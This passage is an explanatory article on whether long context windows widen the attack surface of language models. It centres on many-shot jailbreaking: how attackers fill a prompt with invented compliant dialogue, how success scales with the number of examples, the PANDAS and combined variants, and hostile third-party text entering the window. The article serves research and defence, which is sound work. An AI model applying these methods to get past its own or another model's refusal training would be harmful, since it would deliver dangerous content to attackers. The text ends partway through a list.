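# Long context windows as an attack surface for large language models

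## What a longer context window adds to an attack surface

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at once. In early 2023 a typical window held about as much as a long essay. In late 2026 the windows of the main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold as much as several long novels, so a user can submit a whole codebase or case file at once. In security, a system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put input into it and affect what it does. Since 2024 some researchers have argued that long windows add something new to the attack surface of language models.

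### Tokens and attention

Models read text as tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words or whole words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. A context window's size is the maximum number of tokens it can hold, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that September 2026 model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

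Attention is the operation that lets one token draw on others. At each position, the model scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and carries forward a mixture of the tokens in those proportions. It repeats this many times, in parallel and in successive layers. Because the weights add up to one, a safety instruction gets a smaller share when a hundred thousand other tokens are added, unless the model has learned to score it higher. The work also grows with the square of the context length n, because the model compares every token with every other. Many designs reduce this work. The primer *Gemma 4* describes how Google's open models of that name alternate full attention with layers in which a token draws only on nearby tokens within a span of w, which cuts the work in those layers from the order of n² to n·w.

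### Refusals, and how to count them

A model first learns to predict very large amounts of text, which gives it its general abilities. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests, usually through example answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. This training makes a refusal the most likely response to a harmful request but doesn't guarantee one, and other text in the prompt can make a refusal less likely again. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what refusal training should have prevented.

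Researchers measure jailbreaks by the non-refusal rate, the share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse, or by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the response fulfils the harmful request. If a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 40 and answers 60, but 20 of the answers are wrong or incoherent, the non-refusal rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 40%. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) judged success with a classifier that detects refusals, so its percentages are closer to non-refusal rates. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine. It recorded both a refusal rate and a separate "harm score" between 0 and 1, based on a rubric for each task with criteria such as whether the agent used all the necessary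 tools in the right order. The distinction matters more as prompts get longer, because a very long prompt can also confuse a model, which may then stop refusing without producing anything useful to an attacker.

### From 4,000 tokens to a million

In *LLMs now accept longer inputs, and the best models can use them more effectively*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Burnham and Adamczewski (2025) collected the context window sizes of 123 models released up to June 2025. From the models whose windows were among the ten longest at release, they estimated that window length had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. The table compares some of their figures with newer ones from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's documentation and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

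| Release | Model | Window (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,000 | Epoch AI |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | Epoch AI |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | Epoch AI |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,000,000 | Google DeepMind |
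| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |

Another year of thirtyfold growth, starting from Llama 4 Scout, would have produced windows of 300 million tokens by the spring of 2026, but the large developers have instead settled near one million. Google's Gemini 4 Neon also has a window of that size, with input and output combined, according to the model card cited in NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* (2026). So does Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release the full weights by November 4, according to ANI's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can run a model with released weights without a provider's checks. Larger windows exist at the edges of the market. In *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the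 company Subquadratic claims a window of four million tokens, using a form of attention whose computation does not grow quadratically with the length of the input.

The size of the context window a vendor offers is partly a commercial choice. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, noted in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4's window had grown from 200,000 tokens to a million. He recalled that Anthropic had launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024 with a limit of 200,000, while saying they could accept more than a million. In October 2026, OpenAI raised the default for GPT-6.1 Sol in its coding and office products from 272,000 tokens to 500,000, with a maximum of a million, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). The length at which a model still works reliably is often far below the advertised one.

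### Who writes into the window

A model reads text from four kinds of author, including the application's developer and its user. The developer writes standing instructions, which come first and describe the assistant's purpose. The user writes requests and attaches files.

Third parties write the web pages, emails, code and database entries that the model reads while it works for the user. They need no account and no relationship with the user or the developer. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra lists web search, file search and connections to outside services among the model's tools, and each can bring third-party text into the context window.

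The model is the fourth source of text in its context window. Its earlier answers stay in the conversation, and an agent adds its plans, tool calls and notes. When the history grows too long, the software may compact it by replacing the older part with a summary, which the model often writes too. OpenAI meant its larger default to make compaction rarer, so more of the original history now stays in the context, including anything a third party put there.

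The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each author's part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it was trained to, and one author's text can imitate another's part. Anil and colleagues relied on such imitation when they sent a model a single query containing an invented conversation, including the assistant's replies. They needed the programming interface because the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude did not let users insert a false history.

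### Three premises and a first objection to each

The paper by Anil and colleagues is also where the claim of a new attack surface comes from. Their finding was that hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, all in one prompt, can override refusal training. They called the technique, many-shot jailbreaking, a "fruit-fly" of long-context vulnerabilities, that is, a simple specimen that should teach something about a whole family. The step from the specimen to the family needs an argument, and the argument has three premises:

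1. More text, from more authors, gets into the window.
2. Long input can change a model's behaviour in ways that short input cannot.
3. Developers built safety training and safety checks mostly on short text.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. If only the first is true, attackers have more openings for methods they already had. If the second is true but the third is false, the danger is real but developers have already dealt with much of it.

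A longer context window lets more text reach the model. Programmers used to filter material to save tokens, which also meant that a person or program chose what the model would read. Google Cloud's *Long context* says they should now normally begin by giving the model everything.

A larger space of possible prompts is not by itself a larger risk. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 20,000 different prompts of 4,000 tokens, so even the context windows of 2023 allowed too many prompts for anyone to search. We cannot infer from an increase in that number how many of the prompts are harmful or how hard they are to find.

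The number of authors whose text enters the window is a better reason for concern than the number of prompts. Suppose that documents are 2,000 tokens each and that one in a thousand, a rate invented for illustration, contains hostile instructions. If the documents are independent, the chance that at least one of k documents is hostile is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^k. That is 0.2% for the two documents that fill a 4,000-token window and 39% for the 500 that fill a million-token window. These are only the chances that hostile text enters the window, and a model may well ignore it. Settling how much the number of authors matters would take records from real deployments of how much of the window third parties write, and experiments that add untrusted documents while keeping the hostile passage the same. If the attack success rate per task rises with the number of documents, the extra text is itself a risk.

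The second premise has at least two plausible mechanisms. One is in-context learning, in which a model changes its behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A longer window has room for more examples, and Google Cloud advertises better in-context learning as a benefit of its long-context models. Another is dilution. As a prompt grows, the part that matters for safety makes up a smaller share of it, and possibly receives a smaller share of the model's attention.

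However, short jailbreaks already work, and an attacker who has one does not need a long prompt. Anil and colleagues name several that researchers had published by 2023, including prompts that pit a model's tendency to follow instructions against its refusal training, and short strings of characters found by an optimisation procedure. At OpenAI's list prices, which double for input above 272,000 tokens, a prompt that fills GPT-6 Astra's input limit costs about $18, so price is not much of an obstacle to using a long prompt.

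To show that a longer context window adds to the attack surface, an experiment needs to compare the best long attack with the best short one, on the same model and with similar effort. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would keep the harmful request fixed and vary only the amount and kind of text around it. The experiment also needs harmless tasks at the same lengths as a control, because a model that fails at everything in a long prompt has not become more dangerous. Attack success rate is a better measure than non-refusal rate, which could rise merely because the model is confused. A long attack that does no better than a short one could still matter to a developer who has blocked the short one, though it would only give attackers another way to get the same result.

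The third premise is about developers' habits, and part of the evidence for it is public. Hadeliya and colleagues observe that earlier safety evaluations used short prompts. They put the inputs of LongSafety, a benchmark made for long contexts, at 5,000 tokens, which is 0.5% of a million-token window. There is less public evidence about training. Anthropic's and OpenAI's model pages give window sizes, prices and output limits, but not the lengths of the texts used to train the models to refuse. The checks around a model can also have limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists windows of up to 256,000 tokens for the Gemma 4 models, so a developer who used one of them to screen the input of a million-token model would have to cut a full prompt into at least four pieces, and harmful content could be split between them.

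Developers can train on long text, but it is expensive. A training example of a million tokens has as many tokens as 250 examples of 4,000. Under full attention, it needs 62,500 times as many comparisons as a single 4,000-token example, though designs with local or sparse attention reduce this. There are also many more ways to fill a long prompt than a short one, so a training set of any affordable size covers less of what an attacker might try.

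Whether that is fatal depends on how well the training carries over to longer contexts. Developers could test this by training a model to refuse harmful requests at lengths up to some limit, then testing it well beyond that limit, up to the end of its window, and checking that it has not also begun to refuse harmless long requests. If refusals hold beyond the trained lengths, the third premise describes a backlog that developers can work through. If they weaken soon after, the problem will return each time the window is enlarged.

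## How many examples in one prompt can override refusals

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker puts the harmful question they want answered at the end of the prompt, after many examples of compliance. Each example, usually a question with its answer, is one shot. The attack is a convenient way to test whether long input can do what short input cannot, because only the number of examples has to change.

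Refusal training is meant to handle plain harmful requests, which include no examples. A few-shot attack adds a handful of examples to the request. Wei, Wang and Wang (2023) proposed one called In-Context Attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, and Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, put the usual number of examples in such attacks at 8 to 16. There is no sharp boundary between few and many examples, but Anil and colleagues gave the long version its own name because their evidence indicated that ordinary refusal training works against the short version but fails against the long one.

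Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples can also undo its refusal training, but the attacker needs access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. The changed weights then affect every later conversation, whereas many-shot jailbreaking leaves the weights unchanged and its effect lasts only while the examples are in the context.

### Three tasks and five models

An attacker needs hundreds of harmful answers to build the prompt. Anil and colleagues generated theirs with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. That model was not public, but they point out that openly available models without refusal training can also write the answers, and Ma and colleagues later used several of those models.

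The model wrote about 10,000 harmful questions in four categories of misuse, and the researchers checked 200 from each category by hand. They shuffled the question-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and put the target question last. When they measured success rates, they used the ends of the longer prompts as the shorter prompts. The examples nearest the target question therefore stayed the same as the number of examples increased, which removes one confounder.

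They ran the attack on three kinds of task:

- malicious requests, such as questions about weapons or disinformation;
- yes/no questions from a personality test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism;
- 568 harmless questions, where the attack succeeded if the model insulted the user.

For the malicious requests, Claude 2.0 served as the refusal classifier, prompted with about a dozen labelled cases. Its labels matched human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 test answers. Claude 2.0 was also the target in most of the experiments. The personality test included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B as well. All five models date from 2023 and are now obsolete.

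### Success rates on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 does not work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. That is a fair summary of the trend, but results varied considerably by task. About 8 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. On the personality test, all five models gave the undesirable answer almost every time once the prompt held more than about 128 examples. Harmful responses to malicious requests were harder to elicit. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses in each category, rounded to whole numbers.

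| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 32 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| 64 | 14 | 37 | 33 | 31 |
| 128 | 29 | 51 | 64 | 40 |
| 205 | 39 | 73 | 68 | 57 |

"Consistently" is generous here. With 205 examples, the attack still failed on six out of ten violent or hateful requests.

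The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau up to that length. They give no error bars, but the unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/256, so each rate probably comes from 256 responses. If so, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way for rates near 50%. Rates in three of the four categories rose by ten points or more between 128 and 205 examples. The rate for discrimination rose by three points, which is too little to tell whether it was still climbing.

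An attacker using this method to make Claude 2.0 comply with malicious requests needed a context window that had not existed a year earlier. If about 200 to 250 examples fill 70,000 tokens, each takes up roughly 300 tokens, so only about 13 would fit into the 4,000-token windows of early 2023. Even with 16 examples, the highest success rate in any category was 6%.

Llama 2's context window was only 4,096 tokens. If Llama 2 was given 128 examples in the personality test, as the other models were, the examples averaged 32 tokens or fewer, and the whole attack fit in a short context. The attack depends on the number of examples, so it needs a long window only when each example is long.

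### Examples on a different topic

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may have no correct answers about biological weapons to use as examples in the prompt. If the examples had to match the target question, the attack would work best for people who already had the information they wanted.

Anil and colleagues kept the target questions in the deception category and changed the examples. The attack failed when every example came from the discrimination category. When the examples came from all the categories except deception, it worked about as well as it did with deception examples. A natural reading is that a varied set of examples demonstrates a willingness to answer any question, rather than just one kind.

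Deception was a favourable case for the attack. The researchers repeated the test on all four categories of malicious request, each time leaving out examples from the target question's category. The attack lost some of its strength on most of them, but still improved steadily as they added examples. They suggest that a long enough prompt with varied enough examples might work as a "universal" jailbreak for any request, though they did not build one.

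Transfer across topics removes only the refusal. Examples about fraud or harassment add no knowledge of chemistry or biology, so the attacker gets only information the model already has, and the answer may be wrong. The classifier in these experiments checked whether responses were harmful, not whether they were correct. How much the transfer matters for the most dangerous topics therefore depends on how much information the model can provide about them when it doesn't refuse, which these experiments did not measure.

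Ma and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find the best mixture of 12 example topics for each kind of target question. Mixing topics still worked better than using a single topic, and uneven mixtures worked better than even ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, choosing the mixture this way raised the success rate of a 64-example prompt from 45% to 53%.

### Combining the attack with others

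An attacker can add other jailbreaks to a long prompt of examples. Anil and colleagues tried two, one of which was a short phrase that pits instruction-following against refusal. Adding the phrase to every example and to the target question raised the rate of harmful responses at every prompt length they tried. The combined attack needs fewer examples for the same result, so a developer cannot determine a safe prompt length by testing the many-example attack alone.

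The other was an optimised suffix, a string of 20 tokens that a search procedure had tuned to make a compliant answer more likely. The search needs the model's gradients, so it only works if the attacker has the model's weights. The suffix made harmful responses far more likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it made much less difference when the prompt contained dozens of examples, each with its own copy of the suffix.

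Anil and colleagues suspected that the suffix worked only at the position the search had tuned it for. To check, they tuned a new suffix on prompts that already contained 10 examples and added it only to the final question. The new suffix's effect did not depend strongly on the number of examples, which fits their explanation. The weak first result is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by optimising for a long prompt from the start.

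### A comparison with short attacks

None of this shows that a long attack beats the best short one on the same model. The most useful evidence on that question comes from a second set of experiments, which a separate part of the same research team ran with its own code. They tested Claude 2.0 on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and of attacks meant to get models to fulfil them.

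PAIR, the best of the earlier attacks, uses a second model to keep rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. It succeeded on 2% of the requests. Plain requests and jailbreaks written by people succeeded on none. Many-shot jailbreaking with 128 examples succeeded on 31%, and on about 40% when Anil and colleagues phrased the requests using prompts from other attacks. Examples from the same category as the target question also helped, mainly when there were few examples.

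The comparison is imperfect because the figures for the short attacks came from HarmBench's creators, who used a different judge from the team's GPT-4. That difference probably made the long attack look weaker by comparison. The two judges agreed on 91% of a large set of sample responses, and where they disagreed, HarmBench's judge was more likely to label a response harmful. The gap of 29 percentage points is also too large for the choice of judge to explain easily. On this model, the long prompt was more effective than the short attacks of 2023.

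The 31% can't be carried over to other studies, because success rates depend on how responses are scored and how many times a request is sent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the responses in several ways. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only looked for keywords, and 2.7% of the time when another model judged the content. Even requests without a jailbreak can be effective if the attacker can keep retrying. When the researchers sent each request unchanged 100 times, with some randomness in the model's output, the success rate was 50% under the stricter judge.

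### The condition of invented dialogue

Anil and colleagues list two main limitations of the attack. It requires an interface that accepts invented dialogue, and it occasionally fails when the examples differ from the target question.

This may not give much protection, because the attack does not depend on the standard markers for user and assistant. On the insult task, the researchers swapped the two markers, translated them into another language, or replaced them with labels for question and answer. The attack still worked, if anything slightly better, perhaps because refusal training had covered the usual format most thoroughly. When they used unrelated words as labels, the model's internal representation of each word moved, over the first few exchanges, towards that of the speaker the word stood for. These tests all used models reached through a programming interface, so they do not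 prove that the same text would work when pasted into a chat app.

Another objection is that invented dialogue may work even when it is short. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) argues that simple manipulation of the conversation's context may be enough to get past robust safety measures, and illustrates this with Microsoft's Phi-4. If a short invented history works, an attacker has no reason to write 200 examples, and the weakness is that users can write the assistant's side of the conversation. The zeros in the first rows of the table suggest that short histories did not work on Claude 2.0, at least when they contained only harmful questions and answers.

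Newer evidence suggests that how the examples are presented also matters a great deal. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a related effect, in which bad answers on one narrow subject make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. This misbehaviour increased when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. The strength of the effect depended on the model, the content, and whom the messages appeared to come from. If many-shot jailbreaking works the same way, a million tokens of harmful documents in a research assistant's window are less of a threat than their volume suggests, because the documents, unlike an invented dialogue, are not presented as behaviour to continue.

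### Later open models

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the attack as working generally on language models that are large enough and have a long enough context window, regardless of prompt format or training method. It bases this on the attack's success against models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. Most of the evidence across developers comes from the personality test, where the model only had to answer yes or no. Anil and colleagues kept their code and data private, so outsiders could not simply rerun the harder tasks.

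Ma and colleagues provide the fullest outside test. They attacked five open models released between May and December 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 128 examples. They tried both the plain attack and their own version, PANDAS, which adds approving remarks from the user between examples, examples in which the assistant first refuses and then complies after a correction, and the optimised mixture of topics. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, for the three models with windows of about 128,000 tokens. A guard model, a separate classifier for harmful content, judged the responses.

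| Model | Attack | 8 examples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | plain many-shot | 3 | 16 | 32 | 45 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PANDAS | 20 | 43 | 61 | 74 | 58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | plain many-shot | 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PANDAS | 5 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| GLM-4-9B | plain many-shot | 34 | 34 | 32 | 36 | 33 |
| GLM-4-9B | PANDAS | 43 | 42 | 38 | 41 | 35 |

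Only Llama behaves roughly as Claude 2.0 did, and only up to 64 examples. Beyond that, the plain attack stops improving and PANDAS gets clearly worse. The plain attack drops by three points, which could be chance with 520 instructions. Ma and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiments cannot distinguish. Small models may accept long inputs without retaining them well, or developers may have trained against the attack after its publication, perhaps with prompts of a particular length. Meta did give Llama-3.1-8B safety training aimed at long-context weaknesses.

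On GLM-4-9B, a many-shot attack worked no better than a few-shot one. The model complied with about 1% of the instructions without examples and 34% with 8 examples, and adding another 120 made no difference.

Counting refusals alone would overstate Qwen-2.5-7B's vulnerability, making it look like one of the most vulnerable models in the study. Under the plain attack with 32 examples, 46% of the instructions got at least one response without a refusal phrase, but the guard model found a harmful response for only 9%. With PANDAS and 64 examples, the figures were 81% and 13%. Ma and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often wrote something harmless and loosely related to the request.

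Two features of the method make the PANDAS figures look higher than single-attempt figures would. The researchers tried each instruction three times and counted it as a success if any try worked. If 45% of instructions succeed at least once in three tries, the average success rate of a single try is between 18% and 45%, depending on how much the instructions differ in difficulty. The researchers also tried several placements for the added remarks and reported the best one.

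The prompts also filled only a small part of the larger context windows. One of the other two models, OLMo-2-7B, has a window of about 4,000 tokens and could still take 32 examples, so the examples averaged at most about 128 tokens. A prompt with 128 examples would therefore be at most about 16,000 tokens long, an eighth of the window of the three models in the table. The study provides no evidence about prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

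### Reasoning models and the newest tests

OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran the many-shot attack on o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no training against it. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on a standard set of misuse requests. When they rephrased the requests in the past tense, a known way of making refusals less likely, the rate reached 25%. After reading the responses, they concluded that many cases were ambiguous, since it can be hard to say whether a general answer about a past event breaks a safety policy. The 25% figure is therefore uncertain, but it is still far below Claude 2.0's rate on most kinds of malicious request.

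They also set up tasks with indisputable results. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker filled with examples of wrong answers, such as the correct result plus one. The attack became more successful as the passage grew longer, but at any given length its success fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. Many examples could therefore still influence these models, though enough reasoning could overcome the effect.

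That gives attackers a reason to interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tested an attack that combined 64 examples with text meant to make the model think less. The attack worked noticeably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. On the past-tense misuse requests, however, they saw no clear benefit from extra reasoning, so o1's low attack success rates on ordinary misuse requests may be due more to its refusal training than to its reasoning.

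In the most recent work with the attack, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the plain attack, PANDAS and two multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that their countermeasure substantially reduced success rates on both the open and the commercial models, which implies that at least some of the four attacks still worked without it. But the newest of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025 and is more than a generation behind those of late 2026.

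Chen and colleagues also studied how the examples affect a model's internal state. They put between 1 and 16 examples before a fixed harmful question and recorded the internal state of the two open models at the last token. With one example, the state was close to those for other harmful requests, which the models refuse. As the number of examples increased, it moved toward the states for harmless requests, and it was close to them at 16 examples, which is still well within the few-shot range.

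They explain the movement as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. If Z is the model's internal state for the final question, N the number of examples and L_i the training loss on example i, their approximation for the change in Z is

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z · ∇L_i,

where the sum runs over the examples, the gradients are with respect to the weights, and η is the size of the step. The direction of the change is the one that a step of real fine-tuning on the same examples would produce, although no weight changes. The formula is less helpful on why more examples make the attack stronger. It divides by N, so unless η grows too, 200 examples should move the model about as far as 20 similar ones. The steady drift from 1 to 16 examples is something Chen and colleagues observed in two small models, and their formula does not account for it.

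## How attack success grows with the number of examples

Many-shot jailbreaking gets stronger as an attacker adds examples. Anil and colleagues fitted this growth with a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. A developer could use the fitted curve to work out how many more examples an attacker would need after a given improvement in the model. The curve's shape is also part of the evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning.

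### The power law

The curve describes a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular response. A response with a probability of 100% has a value of 0, one with 50% has 0.69, and one with 1% has 4.6, so the attack gets stronger as the value falls. Anil and colleagues took harmful answers they had generated in advance, calculated the value for each answer after n examples, and averaged over many target questions. They fitted the averages with

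negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of examples. C sets the height of the curve, which starts at C + K when n = 1. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls, and K is the floor it approaches as n grows.

If K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α·log n. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α. Each doubling of the number of examples then lowers the negative log-likelihood by the same percentage, which is about 29% if α is 0.5. If K is positive, the curve flattens as it nears K, and further examples make almost no difference.

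These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an attacker needs a value of 2, which means a probability of about 14% for a single answer. Solving the law for n gives n = (C/(2 − K))^(1/α). The last column assumes 300 tokens per example, roughly the length of the examples in the malicious-request prompts for Claude 2.0.

| C | α | K | Examples needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 30,000 |
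| 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | above 2 | no number is enough | – |

At α = 0.5, doubling C makes the attack four times as long, which hinders an attacker with a 100,000-token window but not one with a million tokens. Halving α puts the attack out of reach of both. To offset the growth of context windows from 4,000 tokens to a million, a developer would have to raise C about 16-fold, then raise it again when windows next grew. Lasting protection requires a much smaller α or a higher K, but the training methods that Anil and colleagues tried mostly raised C.

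The law does not hold at every n. In the personality test, the results for all five models settled onto a straight line only once the prompt contained enough examples. With no examples the formula breaks down, because n^(−α) becomes infinite as n approaches 0. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a bounded version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which equals C + K when there are no examples and begins to fall noticeably when n is comparable to n_c. It fitted the results well even for small n, though they acknowledge that this may simply be because it has an extra parameter.

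### Why the curve does not give a success rate

Converting the average negative log-likelihood back into a probability does not reliably give the attack success rate, even for yes/no questions. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer to one question with certainty and to another with a probability of 0.01%. The average is 4.6 and the success rate is 50%. If the model instead gives the harmful answer to both questions with a probability of 1%, the average is still 4.6, but the success rate is 1%.

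For longer answers, the probability of any one wording can be tiny even when the attack works on many requests. Anil and colleagues summed the values for all the tokens of an answer and, for the malicious requests, got totals of roughly 400 to 560 with 1 to 64 examples. A total of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^174. Yet with 64 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to between 14% and 37% of the requests, depending on the category. Both results can be true because a harmful answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and the calculation covers only one of them.

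For an answer that complies with the request, the value splits into two parts:

−log P(answer) = −log P(comply) − log P(answer, given that the model complies).

The refusal part is 1.0 if a model complies 37% of the time and 2.0 if it complies 14% of the time, so nearly all of the roughly 400 at 64 examples probably comes from the wording. All the example answers came from the same model, so Claude 2.0 could learn from them how that model structures and phrases an answer. Some, possibly most, of the fall in the curve may reflect better imitation of style rather than greater willingness to comply. This could also explain why the exponents for the four categories of malicious request were so similar although the success rates differed.

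The personality test avoids this problem because each answer is a single word. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) partly solved it for longer answers by measuring only the probability that the model would begin with a fixed phrase typical of compliance. This removes most of the influence of style, but a model can comply without using the phrase, or use it and then write something harmless.

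Unlike success rates, log-probabilities can reveal changes long before the attack starts to work. Claude 2.0 produced almost no violent or hateful responses with 16 examples or fewer, so over that range the success rate cannot show whether the attack is getting closer to succeeding. Log-probabilities also take little computation to collect. The model processes each answer using only the text before it, so a single pass over a prompt with 100 examples gives a measurement for every number of examples up to 100. Anil and colleagues arranged the prompts so that neighbouring points on the curve used mostly the same questions. This reduces noise, but it also makes a smooth curve weaker evidence than it would be if the measurements were independent.

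### Prompt format and model size

Changing the format of the invented dialogue moved the line up or down but left its slope roughly the same. Anil and colleagues showed this on the insult task by changing the speaker markers, with a few dozen examples. If K is 0, a change in C multiplies the number of examples needed by the same factor for every target value. A provider that blocked the standard markers could therefore lengthen the attack by a fixed factor at most, and on this task blocking them would not have lengthened it at all.

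Model size, in contrast, affected the slope. Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, all of which had gone through reinforcement learning, and fitted a curve to each. The larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. In the illustrative table, increasing α from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the number of examples from 10,000 to 100. If the pattern held in general, making a model larger would also make it easier to attack, unless better safety training made up for it.

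But the pattern did not hold on every task. For two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), Anil and colleagues found a good fit with

negative log-likelihood = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N),

where N is the number of parameters in the model. In this formula, size affects only the second term, which takes the place of the floor K, while the exponent for examples is the same for every size. The models came from an older family, with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula did not work for the same models on the test for psychopathic traits. So a larger model may learn faster from examples on one task and merely start from a better position on another.

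### Is it ordinary in-context learning?

Anil and colleagues also added solved examples to prompts for six harmless benchmarks, including tests of trivia, common sense and logic. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers followed power laws in the number of examples too. They took this as some evidence that the attack and in-context learning have related mechanisms. In their summary for Anthropic, they say the attack can be regarded as a special case of in-context learning.

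In one sense, the attack is in-context learning by definition, since it changes the model's behaviour through examples alone. Harmful and harmless examples may also act through the same parts of the model. Anil and colleagues point out that if they do, it may be hard to stop the attack without also damaging the model's ability to learn useful tasks from examples.

Finding curves of the same shape for attacks and harmless benchmarks doesn't establish that a single mechanism produces both. Very different processes can produce power laws, and a formula with three adjustable parameters can fit many gently falling curves. The comparison also involved two versions of the model, since the harmless benchmarks ran on the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, while the attacks ran on the finished model. The formula for model size worked on two harmless benchmarks but failed on the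 psychopathy test, which is weak evidence against a single mechanism.

Results from other models only partly fit the law. The flat results for GLM-4-9B fit if its curve had already reached its floor at 8 examples. But a power law with a positive exponent never turns back up, so the law alone can't explain why PANDAS's success on Llama-3.1-8B drops after 64 examples.

A more direct test would be to identify the attention heads (the units that carry out attention in parallel) that a model relies on to learn harmless tasks from examples, and switch them off. If this weakened the attack as much as it weakened harmless learning, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger. Even then, a defence would not have to damage useful learning. The model could use the same heads to recognise both harmless and harmful patterns, while later layers could still determine whether it continues a harmful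 one.

### A theorem about long enough prompts

There is also a theoretical argument that refusals have to give way at some length. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if a model has any probability, however small, of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can bring that behaviour out. The proof depends on four premises:

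1. Every sentence has a true score from −1 to +1 for the behaviour in question, such as politeness.
2. The model's probabilities for text are a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight w and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − w, and w is greater than 0.
3. The parts remain distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad part, the logarithm of each new sentence's probability is higher under the bad part than under the good one by more than β on average, however much text has come before.
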